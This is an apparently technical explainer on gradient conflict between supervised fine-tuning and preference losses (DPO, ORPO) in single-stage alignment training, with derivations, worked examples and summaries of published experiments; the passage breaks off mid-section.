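# Gradient interference between helpfulness and preference objectives in single-stage alignment training

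## What single-stage alignment training is and what interference means

Single-stage alignment training turns a raw language model into an assistant in one training run instead of two. During that run, the model learns to imitate good answers and, at the same time, to rank better answers above worse ones. Gradient interference occurs when a change that helps with one of these objectives sets back the other. This can happen because both objectives change the same parameters, the billions of numbers that determine the model's output.

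### From pretrained model to assistant

In pretraining, developers train a language model on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting model continues text fluently, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. A team of 40 contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts for a first round of training, then ranked the model's outputs on about 33,000 prompts to guide a second. The contractors preferred answers from the resulting model, InstructGPT, at 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 at 175 billion.

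The first round is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Its loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

L_SFT(θ) = −E[ log π_θ(y | x) ]

θ stands for the model's parameters, x for a prompt and y for the example answer. π_θ(y | x) is the probability the model gives that answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. E is the average over the dataset. The loss falls as the model gives the example answers higher probability, and it has no term for bad answers.

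The second round fills this gap by training on preference pairs, each of which contains a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change, and the user prefers that answer. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have a single correct example to imitate.

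InstructGPT's second round needed a separate reward model, trained to predict the rankings, and then reinforcement learning against its scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed both. Their method, DPO, trains on the pairs directly:

L_DPO(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ) ]

The chosen response is y_w and the rejected response is y_l (for "winner" and "loser"). The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model, usually taken after SFT. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference.

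The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of choice. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r and that a person prefers y_w to y_l with probability σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)). Rafailov and colleagues started from the usual reinforcement learning goal of high reward with little drift from the reference model. They showed that, for the model π that best meets this goal, the reward r equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's for the same prompt, which leaves the expression inside σ in the formula.

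At the start of training the model equals its reference, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is one half and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 3. With β = 0.1, the expression inside σ becomes 0.5 and the loss drops to about 0.47. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, it would be the same if the log-probability of the chosen response had fallen by 2 and that of the rejected one by 7. SFT on the chosen response would penalise that outcome.

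### Training on both at once

Most developers still run the two rounds one after the other, though hybrids of SFT and reinforcement learning are becoming more common, according to a survey by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026). For example, Mistral recently trained its small models with SFT followed by an online version of DPO (*Ministral 3*, 2026). For reasoning models, *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) gives the typical order as SFT, an optional DPO stage, and then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The usual argument for this order is stability and better overall performance (*Value Drifts*, 2025).

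Single-stage training merges SFT with the preference stage. There are three common ways to do it.

The simplest form of single-stage training uses one preference dataset and adds two losses together. For each pair, the SFT term raises the probability of the chosen response, and the preference term raises it relative to that of the rejected response. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) introduced one such method, *ORPO*, whose preference term uses odds instead of a reference model. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tests the same arrangement with DPO as the preference term.

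A summed loss can also draw on two datasets, one of example answers and one of preference pairs. Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, samples a batch from each at every step, computes both losses and updates the model on

L(θ) = L_SFT(θ) + λ L_DPO(θ)

with λ = 0.1. This λ is the preference weight. Conventions differ between papers. *Mitigating Mismatch* multiplies the SFT term by λ, so its preference weight is 1/λ. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, put λ on DPO and 1 − λ on SFT, which makes the preference weight λ/(1 − λ); their 0.75 is a weight of 3.

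The third way is to alternate between the objectives. At each step ALRIGHT, a method by Fernando and colleagues, randomly chooses, with weighted odds, whether to update the model on a DPO batch or an SFT batch. On average this follows the same weighted sum, but no step has to hold both computations in memory. A variant, MAXRIGHT, replaces the random choice by picking whichever objective is further from its own best value, after weighting.

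A training run can use a combined loss and still have more than one stage. *Keepace.ai* (2026), a report on a sports and health model, describes DPO with an added SFT term as a second stage after ordinary SFT. The phrase "one-stage" can mislead. Liu and colleagues use it for DPO because DPO needs no separate reward model, but the DPO run they have in mind still starts from a model that has been through SFT.

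A single run is simpler to manage than two, with one schedule to tune and no intermediate checkpoint to choose. Merging the stages can also save memory, but that saving comes from dropping the reference model. Hong and colleagues point out that DPO keeps two models loaded and needs four forward passes per batch (two responses through two models), while ORPO, which has no reference model, needs two. Kolář's single-stage run keeps its reference model, so it doesn't get this saving. Summing losses over two datasets can even use more resources than sequential training. On a model with a billion parameters, Fernando and colleagues measured over 50% more running time and over 35% more GPU use, while their alternating methods added almost no overhead.

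The third attraction is less forgetting. In two-stage training, the model stops training on the first objective when the second stage begins, and Fernando and colleagues argue that it gradually loses what it learned. Joint training keeps both signals present throughout. Mixing objectives to limit this kind of loss is older than DPO. Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made their model worse at some standard language tasks, and they greatly reduced the damage by mixing in updates on pretraining text. More recently, *SRFT* (2025) applied single-stage training to SFT plus reinforcement learning to improve efficiency and reduce forgetting.

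### What a step on one objective does to the other

Keeping both signals present has a drawback if they conflict, and gradients can be used to define that conflict. The gradient of a loss is a list with one number per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters, which moves them in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

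Write g_S for the gradient of the SFT loss and g_P for that of the preference loss, both at the current parameters θ. Take one step on SFT alone, with step size α:

θ′ = θ − α g_S

To see what happens to the preference loss, expand it around θ and keep only the first-order term:

L_P(θ′) ≈ L_P(θ) + g_P · (θ′ − θ) = L_P(θ) − α (g_P · g_S)

The dot denotes the inner product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. If the inner product is positive, the SFT step also lowers the preference loss; if it is negative, the step raises that loss, in proportion to the size of the product. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) derives the same expression for any two samples, tasks or datasets. The inner product is the same in either order, so a preference step with equal α changes the SFT loss by the same amount and in the same direction.

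The inner product of two gradients depends on their lengths as well as the angle between them. Dividing it by the product of their lengths gives the cosine of that angle, which runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (right angles) to +1 (same direction). *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls two gradients conflicting when this cosine is below zero.

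In a two-parameter example, let g_S = (2, 1) and g_P = (−2, 2). The inner product is −4 + 2 = −2 and the cosine is about −0.32, so the gradients conflict. With α = 0.01, a step on SFT alone lowers the SFT loss by 0.05 and raises the preference loss by 0.02. A step on preferences alone lowers the preference loss by 0.08 and raises the SFT loss by 0.02. A single-stage run with a summed loss instead follows the sum of the gradients, which is (0, 3) at λ = 1. That step lowers the SFT loss by 0.03 and the preference loss by 0.06, so the conflict slows progress but does not stop it.

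If the SFT gradient is five times as long, (10, 5), but points in the same direction, the cosine is still −0.32. The sum is now (8, 7), and a step along it lowers the SFT loss by 1.15 but raises the preference loss by 0.02. The angle is the same in both cases, so the gradients' lengths determine whether the step lowers or raises the preference loss.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

Opposed gradient directions and unequal gradient sizes are separate conditions, as the example shows. Opposition is measured at one moment in training, on one batch of data. Yu and colleagues state that conflict is not harmful on its own, because the averaged gradient still lowers the combined loss. They expect damage when conflict coincides with a large difference in size and with high curvature, meaning that the gradients change quickly from one point to the next. Under high curvature, the first-order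 estimate overstates the gain on the objective with the larger gradient and understates the harm to the other.

Unequal gradient lengths can matter even when the gradients don't conflict. Suppose the SFT and preference gradients are at right angles and the SFT gradient is ten times as long. To first order, a step along either gradient leaves the other loss unchanged. But each loss falls in proportion to the square of its own gradient's length, so the SFT loss falls a hundred times as fast, and the model may have learned very little from the preference objective by the end of the run. Yu and colleagues measure the difference in length separately from the angle, with a ratio that equals 1 when the gradients have the same length and approaches 0 as their lengths diverge. In the two-parameter example, the ratio is 0.97 before the SFT gradient is lengthened and 0.48 after.

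Negative transfer means that an objective ends up worse in the finished model when trained together with another than when trained alone, so detecting it takes at least two runs. Conflict at many steps need not produce it, since later steps can recover the lost progress. It can also occur when the gradients never oppose each other. An alternating run of 10,000 updates may give each objective only 5,000, and either could end up worse than in a model that spent all 10,000 on it. The word "interference" can refer to either gradient conflict or negative transfer. In *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) define it by a negative inner product between two examples' gradients, and remark in a footnote that the literature commonly uses the word for negative transfer.

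Forgetting happens when a model learns one thing, then trains on another and gets worse at the first. A purely single-stage run has no earlier stage to forget. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) report suggestive evidence that forgetting in sequential training can occur without opposed gradients. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on one set of preferences and then on another. When helpfulness pairs came first and harmlessness pairs second, accuracy on the helpfulness pairs fell from 66.1% to 55.4%, where 50% means no change from the starting model. The gradients of the two objectives were nearly at right angles throughout, though the team measured them only for the small set of added parameters it trained.

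Such a result is consistent with the calculus. By the end of a first stage, the model is near a minimum of the first loss, where the gradient is small and the first-order term predicts almost no change. But the loss generally rises if the model moves far enough from that minimum, because of higher-order terms that the expansion leaves out. Bhandari and colleagues do not settle on a mechanism, but their candidates include this kind of drift and a difference in the strength of the two training signals.

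### Which "helpfulness"?

Here, helpfulness means the instruction-following objective that SFT trains on example answers. Much of the safety literature instead contrasts helpfulness with harmlessness and treats both as kinds of *preference*, where annotators pick the more helpful or the less harmful of two answers. The Bhandari experiment and *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) both use helpfulness in this second sense. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* pairs a helpfulness preference with a second preference and reports a "preference-pair conflict rate", the share of response pairs on which the two objectives favour different answers. This rate is based on labels and can be computed before training starts, whereas the conflict rate in a training run is the share of measured steps at which two gradients have a negative inner product.

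The two contrasts need not coincide, because examples of polite refusal may appear in the SFT data, the preference pairs or both. A finding that helpful and harmless preferences conflict therefore does not show whether SFT and preference training conflict. Helpful and harmless answers may also conflict within the preference data in a run where SFT and DPO do not.

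## Working out the two gradients of a combined loss

Whether SFT and preference training oppose each other on a given pair depends on the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Combined losses differ mainly in how they weight these two gradients. ORPO is a convenient first example because Hong and colleagues built it for single-stage training and derived its gradient.

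### ORPO term by term

For each preference pair, the ORPO loss is

L_ORPO(θ) = L_SFT(θ) + λ L_OR(θ)

The first term is the SFT loss on the chosen response, averaged over its tokens. The second compares the odds of the two responses. ORPO first converts the probability of a response y with |y| tokens into a per-token figure,

P(y | x) = π_θ(y | x)^(1/|y|)

which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Without this step, a long response would look improbable merely because it is long. The odds are P/(1 − P), so a P of 0.8 gives odds of 4. With the subscripts w and l for the chosen and rejected responses, the preference term is

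L_OR(θ) = −log σ( log(odds_w / odds_l) )

As in DPO, the loss falls as the chosen response pulls ahead of the rejected one. Its gradient is

∇L_OR = −δ h

δ = 1 / (1 + odds_w / odds_l)

h = ∇log P_w / (1 − P_w) − ∇log P_l / (1 − P_l)

The published formula lacks the minus sign because the paper's appendix differentiates log σ instead of −log σ. With the sign restored, a training step moves the parameters along +h, towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one.

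The factor δ sets the size of the step. It is 0.5 when the odds are equal, 0.2 when the chosen response has four times the odds of the rejected one, and 0.8 when the reverse is true. Pairs the model already ranks correctly therefore contribute little.

The factors 1/(1 − P) come from differentiating the log-odds, and they increase with P, from 1.1 at P = 0.1 to 2 at P = 0.5 and 10 at P = 0.9. In their preprint, Hong and colleagues mistakenly wrote that the factor amplifies the gradient when the likelihood is low, but they corrected this in the published version.

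Suppose the model misranks a pair, with P_w = 0.2 and P_l = 0.5. The preference step is then 0.8 × (1.25 ∇log P_w − 2 ∇log P_l), or 1.0 ∇log P_w − 1.6 ∇log P_l, which puts more weight on lowering the probability of the rejected response than on raising that of the chosen one. Swapping the two probabilities gives 0.4 ∇log P_w − 0.25 ∇log P_l, a weaker step that puts more weight on raising the chosen response. At the low per-token probabilities typical of early training, around 0.1, both 1/(1 − P) factors are close to 1 and have little effect on the step.

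Hong and colleagues used a ratio of odds instead of a ratio of probabilities because they wanted a mild penalty on the rejected response. With P_w = 0.6 and P_l = 0.3, the log of the probability ratio is 0.69, but the log odds ratio is 1.25. The odds ratio therefore reaches the flat part of the log-sigmoid sooner, where the gradient is small. In their comparison on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, the probability ratio quickly drove the log-probabilities of rejected responses below −4. The odds ratio did so only after the model had begun to overfit.

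### SFT alone also raises the rejected response

Hong and colleagues motivated the penalty with a pilot experiment. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model, on the chosen responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons between assistant replies. Although the model never trained on the rejected responses, their log-probabilities rose along with those of the chosen ones and sometimes ended up higher.

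Their explanation is that the SFT loss contains no penalty for rejected responses. This accounts for why nothing stops the rise, but not for why the rise happens. For that, write g_w for the gradient of log π_θ(y_w | x) and g_l for the gradient of log π_θ(y_l | x). An SFT step of size α moves the parameters by α g_w, and to first order the rejected response changes by

Δ log π_θ(y_l | x) ≈ α (g_w · g_l)

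The rejected response becomes more likely whenever this inner product is positive. The two responses in a pair answer the same prompt, usually in the same language and register and with many of the same words, so a change that makes the model better at dialogue in general makes both more likely.

The effect also occurs in larger models. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model on its own correct solutions to grade-school maths problems. Its incorrect solutions also became more probable, and stayed close in probability to the correct ones.

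### The condition for conflict

A preference loss moves the parameters in a different direction. For DPO, the gradient on one pair is

∇L_DPO = −βc (g_w − g_l)

where c = σ(r_l − r_w), and r_w and r_l are the implicit rewards β log(π_θ/π_ref) of the two responses. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates this gradient into a positive-learning part, which raises the chosen response, and a negative-learning part, which lowers the rejected one. Both parts carry the same weight. The number βc is always positive, so it changes the length of the step but not its direction.

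SFT on the chosen response moves along g_w, and DPO moves along g_w − g_l. The inner product of these two directions is

g_w · (g_w − g_l) = |g_w|² − g_w · g_l

The objectives conflict on this pair only if g_w · g_l, the inner product of the two responses' gradients, exceeds |g_w|². The pilot suggests that this inner product is positive, which is not enough to establish a conflict.

Equivalently, the two gradients conflict when the cosine between g_w and g_l exceeds |g_w|/|g_l|. Since no cosine exceeds 1, conflict requires the rejected response to have the larger gradient. This can happen when the rejected response is much longer than the chosen one, because a response's gradient is a sum over its tokens. ORPO removes this effect by dividing by length. Its condition has the same form but uses gradients averaged over tokens, and conflict requires (∇log P_w · ∇log P_l)/(1 − P_l) to exceed |∇log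 P_w|²/(1 − P_w).

Consider a toy model that has one free parameter, a logit, for every possible response. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Let p be the list of those probabilities and e_w the list with a 1 in the chosen response's place and 0 elsewhere. Then g_w = e_w − p and g_l = e_l − p, so p cancels from the difference and the preference direction is e_w − e_l. Its inner product with the SFT direction is

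(e_w − p) · (e_w − e_l) = 1 − p_w + p_l

This is positive for every softmax distribution because p_w is below 1 and p_l is above 0, so SFT and DPO on the same pair could never conflict in a model that stored each response separately. They can conflict only if the responses share parameters, so that lowering the rejected response's probability also lowers the chosen one's.

The toy model also shows that a rise in the rejected response's probability is weak evidence of gradient conflict. Let the chosen and rejected responses each have probability 0.05, and let a third response have probability 0.9. An SFT step on the chosen response takes probability mass mainly from the third, so the rejected response's probability rises too (g_w · g_l is about 0.72). But |g_w|² is larger, about 1.72, so the gradients do not conflict.

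All of this assumes that SFT trains on the chosen response of the same pair. If the SFT examples come from a separate dataset, let g_s be the gradient of the log-probability of an example answer. The inner product becomes g_s · g_w − g_s · g_l, which can take either sign because it no longer contains the guaranteed positive term |g_w|². It is positive if raising the log-probability of the example answer raises that of the chosen response more than that of the rejected one, and negative if it favors the rejected one. Even when the dataset is shared, two objectives that agree on every pair can still conflict on a batch, because the inner product of the batch gradients includes terms between responses from different pairs.

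### A worked example

Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, with |g_w| = 1, |g_l| = 2 and a cosine of 0.8 between them. SFT moves the parameters along g_w, and the preference loss moves them along g_w − g_l. These directions conflict because g_w · g_l = 1.6 is larger than |g_w|² = 1, so their inner product is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. The cosine between them is −0.45.

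Per unit of step size, SFT alone raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 1 and that of the rejected response by 1.6, so the margin between them shrinks by 0.6 even though SFT trains only on the chosen response. The preference step alone widens the margin by 1.8, but it lowers both log-probabilities, the chosen response's by 0.6 and the rejected response's by 2.4.

The update for a combined loss follows g_w + w(g_w − g_l), where w is the effective preference weight. The changes are 1 − 0.6w for the chosen response, 1.6 − 2.4w for the rejected response and −0.6 + 1.8w for the margin.

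| Effective preference weight w | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SFT alone) | +1.0 | +1.6 | −0.6 |
| 0.5 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| 1 | +0.4 | −0.8 | +1.2 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −3.2 | +3.0 |

The margin grows once w passes 0.33. The rejected response starts to fall at 0.67, and above 1.67 the chosen response falls as well. A fixed weight between 0.67 and 1.67 therefore serves both objectives, even though they conflict, because the step raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one.

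On a conflicting pair, the chosen response's probability rises for any w below |g_w|²/(g_w · g_l − |g_w|²), and the rejected response's probability falls for any w above (g_w · g_l)/(|g_l|² − g_w · g_l). The second threshold is lower than the first unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction, so any weight between the thresholds has both effects. This range narrows as the gradients approach parallel, and a single weight may not suit thousands of pairs at once.

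The effective weight w depends on more than the λ in the loss. For DPO added to the SFT loss, w = λβc, and c starts at one half when the model equals its reference. With λ = 1 and β = 0.1, w is only 0.05 at the start. But many implementations average the SFT loss over tokens while leaving DPO as a sum. This divides the SFT gradient by the length of the response, so w = λβc|y_w|. For a chosen response of 200 tokens, w then starts at 10. As the model learns the pair, c shrinks towards 0 and w falls with it. Once the expression inside DPO's σ reaches 6, w is back to about 0.05. A run can therefore pass through several rows of the table while λ stays fixed.

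Hong and colleagues saw the same order of events when they varied λ in ORPO, training Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with three settings. At λ = 0.1, the log-probability of the rejected responses did not fall and stayed close to that of the chosen responses. At 0.5, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. At 1.0, both became less likely. These thresholds depend on the model and data. In their OPT-350M run on HH-RLHF, λ = 1.0 made the rejected responses less likely but left the chosen ones about as likely as after SFT alone.

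### Gradient entanglement

The inequality g_w · g_l > |g_w|² is also the condition under which DPO alone, without SFT, makes the chosen response less probable. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) derived it for that purpose in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. Under DPO, the chosen response's log-probability changes in proportion to |g_w|² − g_w · g_l, and the rejected one's in proportion to g_w · g_l − |g_l|². Each change depends on the other response's gradient, a dependence they call gradient entanglement. The margin always grows, but both log-probabilities may rise or both may fall.

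To first order, a DPO step lowers the probability of a chosen response exactly when the DPO and SFT gradients on that response conflict. This is useful because many teams have logged these drops in probability, but few have measured the gradient conflict.

Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on TL;DR, a dataset of preferences between summaries. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected summaries both tended to fall, and the rejected gradient often had the larger norm, as the condition requires.

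Looking at single tokens helps explain why the inner product gets so large. Suppose two responses differ in one word and then continue identically. The differing words have opposed gradients, so DPO separates them cleanly, but the shared words that follow have nearly parallel gradients because both responses select the same token in a similar context. Under an assumption about how the model predicts those shared words, a DPO step provably lowers the log-probability, in the chosen response, of each shared word after the difference, so a longer shared ending means a larger total fall.

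In a sentiment task with GPT-2 small, the chosen response became more probable when the two responses were "Positive" and "Negative". Its probability fell when both responses ended in "sentiment", and fell further when both ended in "sentiment based on my judgement". The cosine between the two gradients was negative in the one-word case and rose with the length of the shared ending. The task is artificial, but edited responses and corrected solutions also often share long passages with the originals.

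Their analysis also suggests a remedy, which is to weight the two log-probabilities so that the ratio of the chosen response's weight to the rejected response's equals |g_l|/|g_w|. In the worked example this ratio is 2. A combined loss gives the chosen gradient weight 1 + w and the rejected gradient weight w, so a ratio of 2 requires w = 1, which is inside the range that serves both objectives.

*ASFT* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) attributes the problem to the pairwise loss itself, arguing that it lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises that of chosen ones. The paper differentiates the loss with respect to the two probabilities, and the derivative for the rejected response is indeed larger whenever that response is the less probable of the two. But the derivatives with respect to the *log*-probabilities are equal and opposite, so the asymmetry depends on the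 choice of variable. How fast each response's probability actually changes depends on g_w and g_l.

Their alternative treats each response separately instead of comparing the two. Its alignment loss is −log π_θ(y_w | x) − log(1 − π_θ(y_l | x)), which moves the parameters along g_w − o_l g_l, where o_l is the odds of the rejected response. If that response has probability 0.1, its gradient has a weight of only one ninth, and conflict with SFT would require g_w · g_l to exceed nine times |g_w|². Conflict is therefore rare, but the loss also barely lowers the probability of a rejected response that is already fairly improbable.

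### Where the lost probability goes

If the chosen and rejected responses both become less probable, other responses must become more probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where training reduces the preference loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen responses. They call it benign if the probability moves to responses about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

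Their simplest experiments used one prompt and one-token answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" raised the probabilities of "No" and "Never".

This seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues, who proved that DPO makes the chosen response more likely when answers are a single token. The results differ because their proof freezes everything except the model's last layer, much like the toy model with free logits, while Razin and colleagues also allow changes to the hidden embedding, the vector that the network computes from the prompt. A token's logit is the inner product of this vector and the token's unembedding vector.

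A two-dimensional example shows what goes wrong. Let the unembeddings be (1, 0) for "No", (1, −1) for "Never" and (−1, 2) for "Yes". The preference loss moves the hidden embedding along the difference between "No" and "Never", which is (0, 1). A unit step in that direction lowers the logit of "Never" by 1, leaves that of "No" unchanged and raises that of "Yes" by 2. The margin between "No" and "Never" grows as intended, but probability shifts from both to "Yes". Because "No" and "Never" are similar, subtracting one from the other removes almost everything they share, and a third token can align with the remainder better than "No" does. Updates to the unembeddings still favour "No", so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

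For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). With H_w and H_l for the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of each response, it is

CHES = H_w · H_l − |H_w|²

The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score has the same form as the conflict condition, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. Computing it takes one forward pass over the data and no gradients. In experiments with three models trained on subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, the ranking by CHES score exactly matched the ranking by severity of displacement. Training on pairs with high scores made the chosen responses less likely, while training on pairs with low scores made them more likely.

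The most troubling result comes from the safety experiment, in which the team sampled two answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of a set of unsafe prompts, marked refusals as preferred, and trained the model with DPO. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT, the rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The models already refused most of these prompts, so both answers were refusals in over 70% of pairs. When DPO lowered the probability of the dispreferred refusal, it also lowered the probability of the preferred one, and compliant answers became more likely. The experiment used no helpfulness objective, so preference training can damage refusals even without competition from SFT.

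Adding an SFT term prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did. Plain DPO caused no displacement when the pairs consisted of human-labelled answers from a range of models. Better-separated pairs would therefore largely avoid the problem that the SFT term addresses.

### The SFT term as an anchor

In the notation above, adding SFT to DPO adds a multiple of g_w to the step, and this term always pushes up the probability of the chosen response. SFT therefore repairs a weakness of the preference loss here, whereas accounts of single-stage training usually describe the preference loss as a threat to what SFT taught.

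Pang and colleagues give the clearest comparison. They sampled solutions to maths problems from GSM8K, paired correct ones with incorrect ones, and trained the Llama-2 70B chat model on the same pairs with different losses. SFT on the correct solutions alone reached 65.2% accuracy and DPO alone reached 61.8%, while DPO plus an SFT term of equal nominal weight reached 73.1%. The combined loss beat both separate losses, which is the opposite of negative transfer. The log-probability of the correct solutions fell during training under DPO alone but rose when the SFT term was added.

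Running SFT first was no substitute for the combined loss. DPO scored 60.3% when it started from a model already fine-tuned on the correct solutions, and the log-probability of those solutions fell more steeply. The combined loss scored 73.1% from either starting point. It did better because it includes g_w in every update, whereas an earlier SFT stage cannot influence the direction of later steps. These results cover only one model on one kind of task, where the chosen answer is known to be correct. Imitating the chosen response is safer there than in a dataset where it is only the better of two poor answers.

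Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give a theoretical reason for the same loss. Preference data cover only some of the possible responses, so a reward learned from them may be badly wrong elsewhere. Their remedy, pessimism, is to look for the model that does best against an adversarially chosen reward, which must fit the observed preferences but otherwise scores the model as low as possible. They prove that, under regularity conditions, this problem reduces to minimising a single loss, DPO plus an SFT term on a suitable baseline distribution, such as the chosen responses. They also prove that, for their theoretical algorithm, the performance gap to any competing model well covered by the data shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

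Liu, Lu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three possible responses, a, b and c, whose true values are 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain one comparison, in which a beats b. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever b has probability 0, no matter how the rest is divided between a and c, so a model that gives c half the probability counts as optimal. With an SFT term on a, the only optimum puts all the probability on a. They add that tuning β cannot replace the SFT term, because β only rescales the gradient of each pair, while the SFT term changes its direction.

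The example concerns the solutions the loss *permits*. If each response had its own free logit, small DPO steps starting from equal probabilities for a and b would raise the probability of a every time and never reach the bad solution. A model can reach it only if the responses share parameters, as in the "No" and "Never" case.

Yuan and colleagues' general condition implies that anchoring with an SFT term makes it easier for the chosen response's probability to rise but harder for the rejected response's probability to fall. In the worked example, the rejected response's probability rises for any w below 0.67. If the rejected responses are dangerous instructions, a healthy-looking curve for the chosen responses doesn't show whether the dangerous ones have become less likely.

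A fall in the chosen response's log-probability is not always worth preventing. *AIPO* (2024), a study of repeated rounds of preference training, found that a variant of DPO kept improving although the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell. It still added an SFT term to guard against instability from rapid changes in the model's output. Razin and colleagues infer from DPO's success on general instruction-following that displacement is often benign in that setting.

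The combination has since become routine. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as a built-in option in TRL, a widely used training library, with both losses weighted at 1. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used Pang and colleagues' loss and found that it outperformed plain DPO in its setting too.

### Does a common objective rule out conflict?

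A more sweeping claim is that the two kinds of training cannot really conflict because they serve one goal. Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, make it for SFT and reinforcement learning. They start from the objective

J(θ) = E[ r(τ) ] − μ KL(π_demo ‖ π_θ)

where τ is an answer sampled from the model, r its reward, and π_demo the distribution of the demonstrations. The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from that of the demonstrations, and μ sets how much this counts. The gradient of J is a sum of two parts. One is the reinforcement learning gradient on the model's own answers, and the other is μ times the SFT gradient on the demonstrations. Since both parts belong to one objective, they conclude, the two can train jointly "without intrinsic conflict".

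The derivation is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Any two losses can be added into one objective, even when their gradients point in opposite directions. For example, the gradients of (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)² at θ = 0 are −2 and +2.

The same thing can happen inside J. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the demonstration always gives the first, and only the second earns a reward of 1. Let p be the model's probability of the first answer. The reward term always pushes p down, while the SFT term pushes it up. For μ below 1, training settles at p = μ, where neither term is at its best value. At μ = 0.3, the model gives the demonstrated answer 30% of the time, and its average reward is 70% of the maximum.

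At a minimum of a weighted sum of two losses, the weighted gradients add up to zero. Unless both gradients are zero, they must point in exactly opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. Joint training that converges therefore tends to end with the gradients in conflict, so a negative cosine late in a run is not in itself a sign that something has gone wrong.

A narrower version of the claim is still true. If the demonstrations earn high reward, both terms favour the same answers, and one model may do well on both. Whether the demonstrations earn high reward depends on the data, and even when they do, a small batch can produce opposed gradients by chance.

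The method that Lv and colleagues then built switches between SFT and reinforcement learning based on how often the model's own attempts at a question succeed, rather than summing the two losses at a constant weight. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it scored 7 points above their strongest baseline on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems. This is good evidence for choosing the training signal according to what the model can already do, but it does not test whether the two gradients agree when a single update contains both.

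## Choosing between one stage and two

Two controlled comparisons on 8-billion-parameter Llama models support opposite conclusions about whether to merge SFT with preference training. Fernando and colleagues got much better results from joint training than from SFT followed by DPO. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) got much better results from ORPO, a method designed for single-stage training, when they ran SFT separately first. The studies differ in many other ways, so both findings can be right.

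### The case for joint training

Fernando and colleagues start with theory. They give DPO a share m of the total weight and SFT the rest. They then judge a model by its gap from the best possible trade-off at that weight:

gap(θ) = m L_DPO(θ) + (1 − m) L_SFT(θ) − min_θ′ [ m L_DPO(θ′) + (1 − m) L_SFT(θ′) ]

Their first theorem shows that, on some datasets, DPO followed by SFT leaves a gap that stays above a fixed positive number however long the two stages run. Their second theorem shows that the expected gap for ALRIGHT, which alternates at random between the objectives, shrinks at least as fast as log T/√T on any dataset, where T is the number of steps. Going from 10,000 steps to a million cuts that bound by a factor of nearly 7.

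Both theorems assume a simplified language model:

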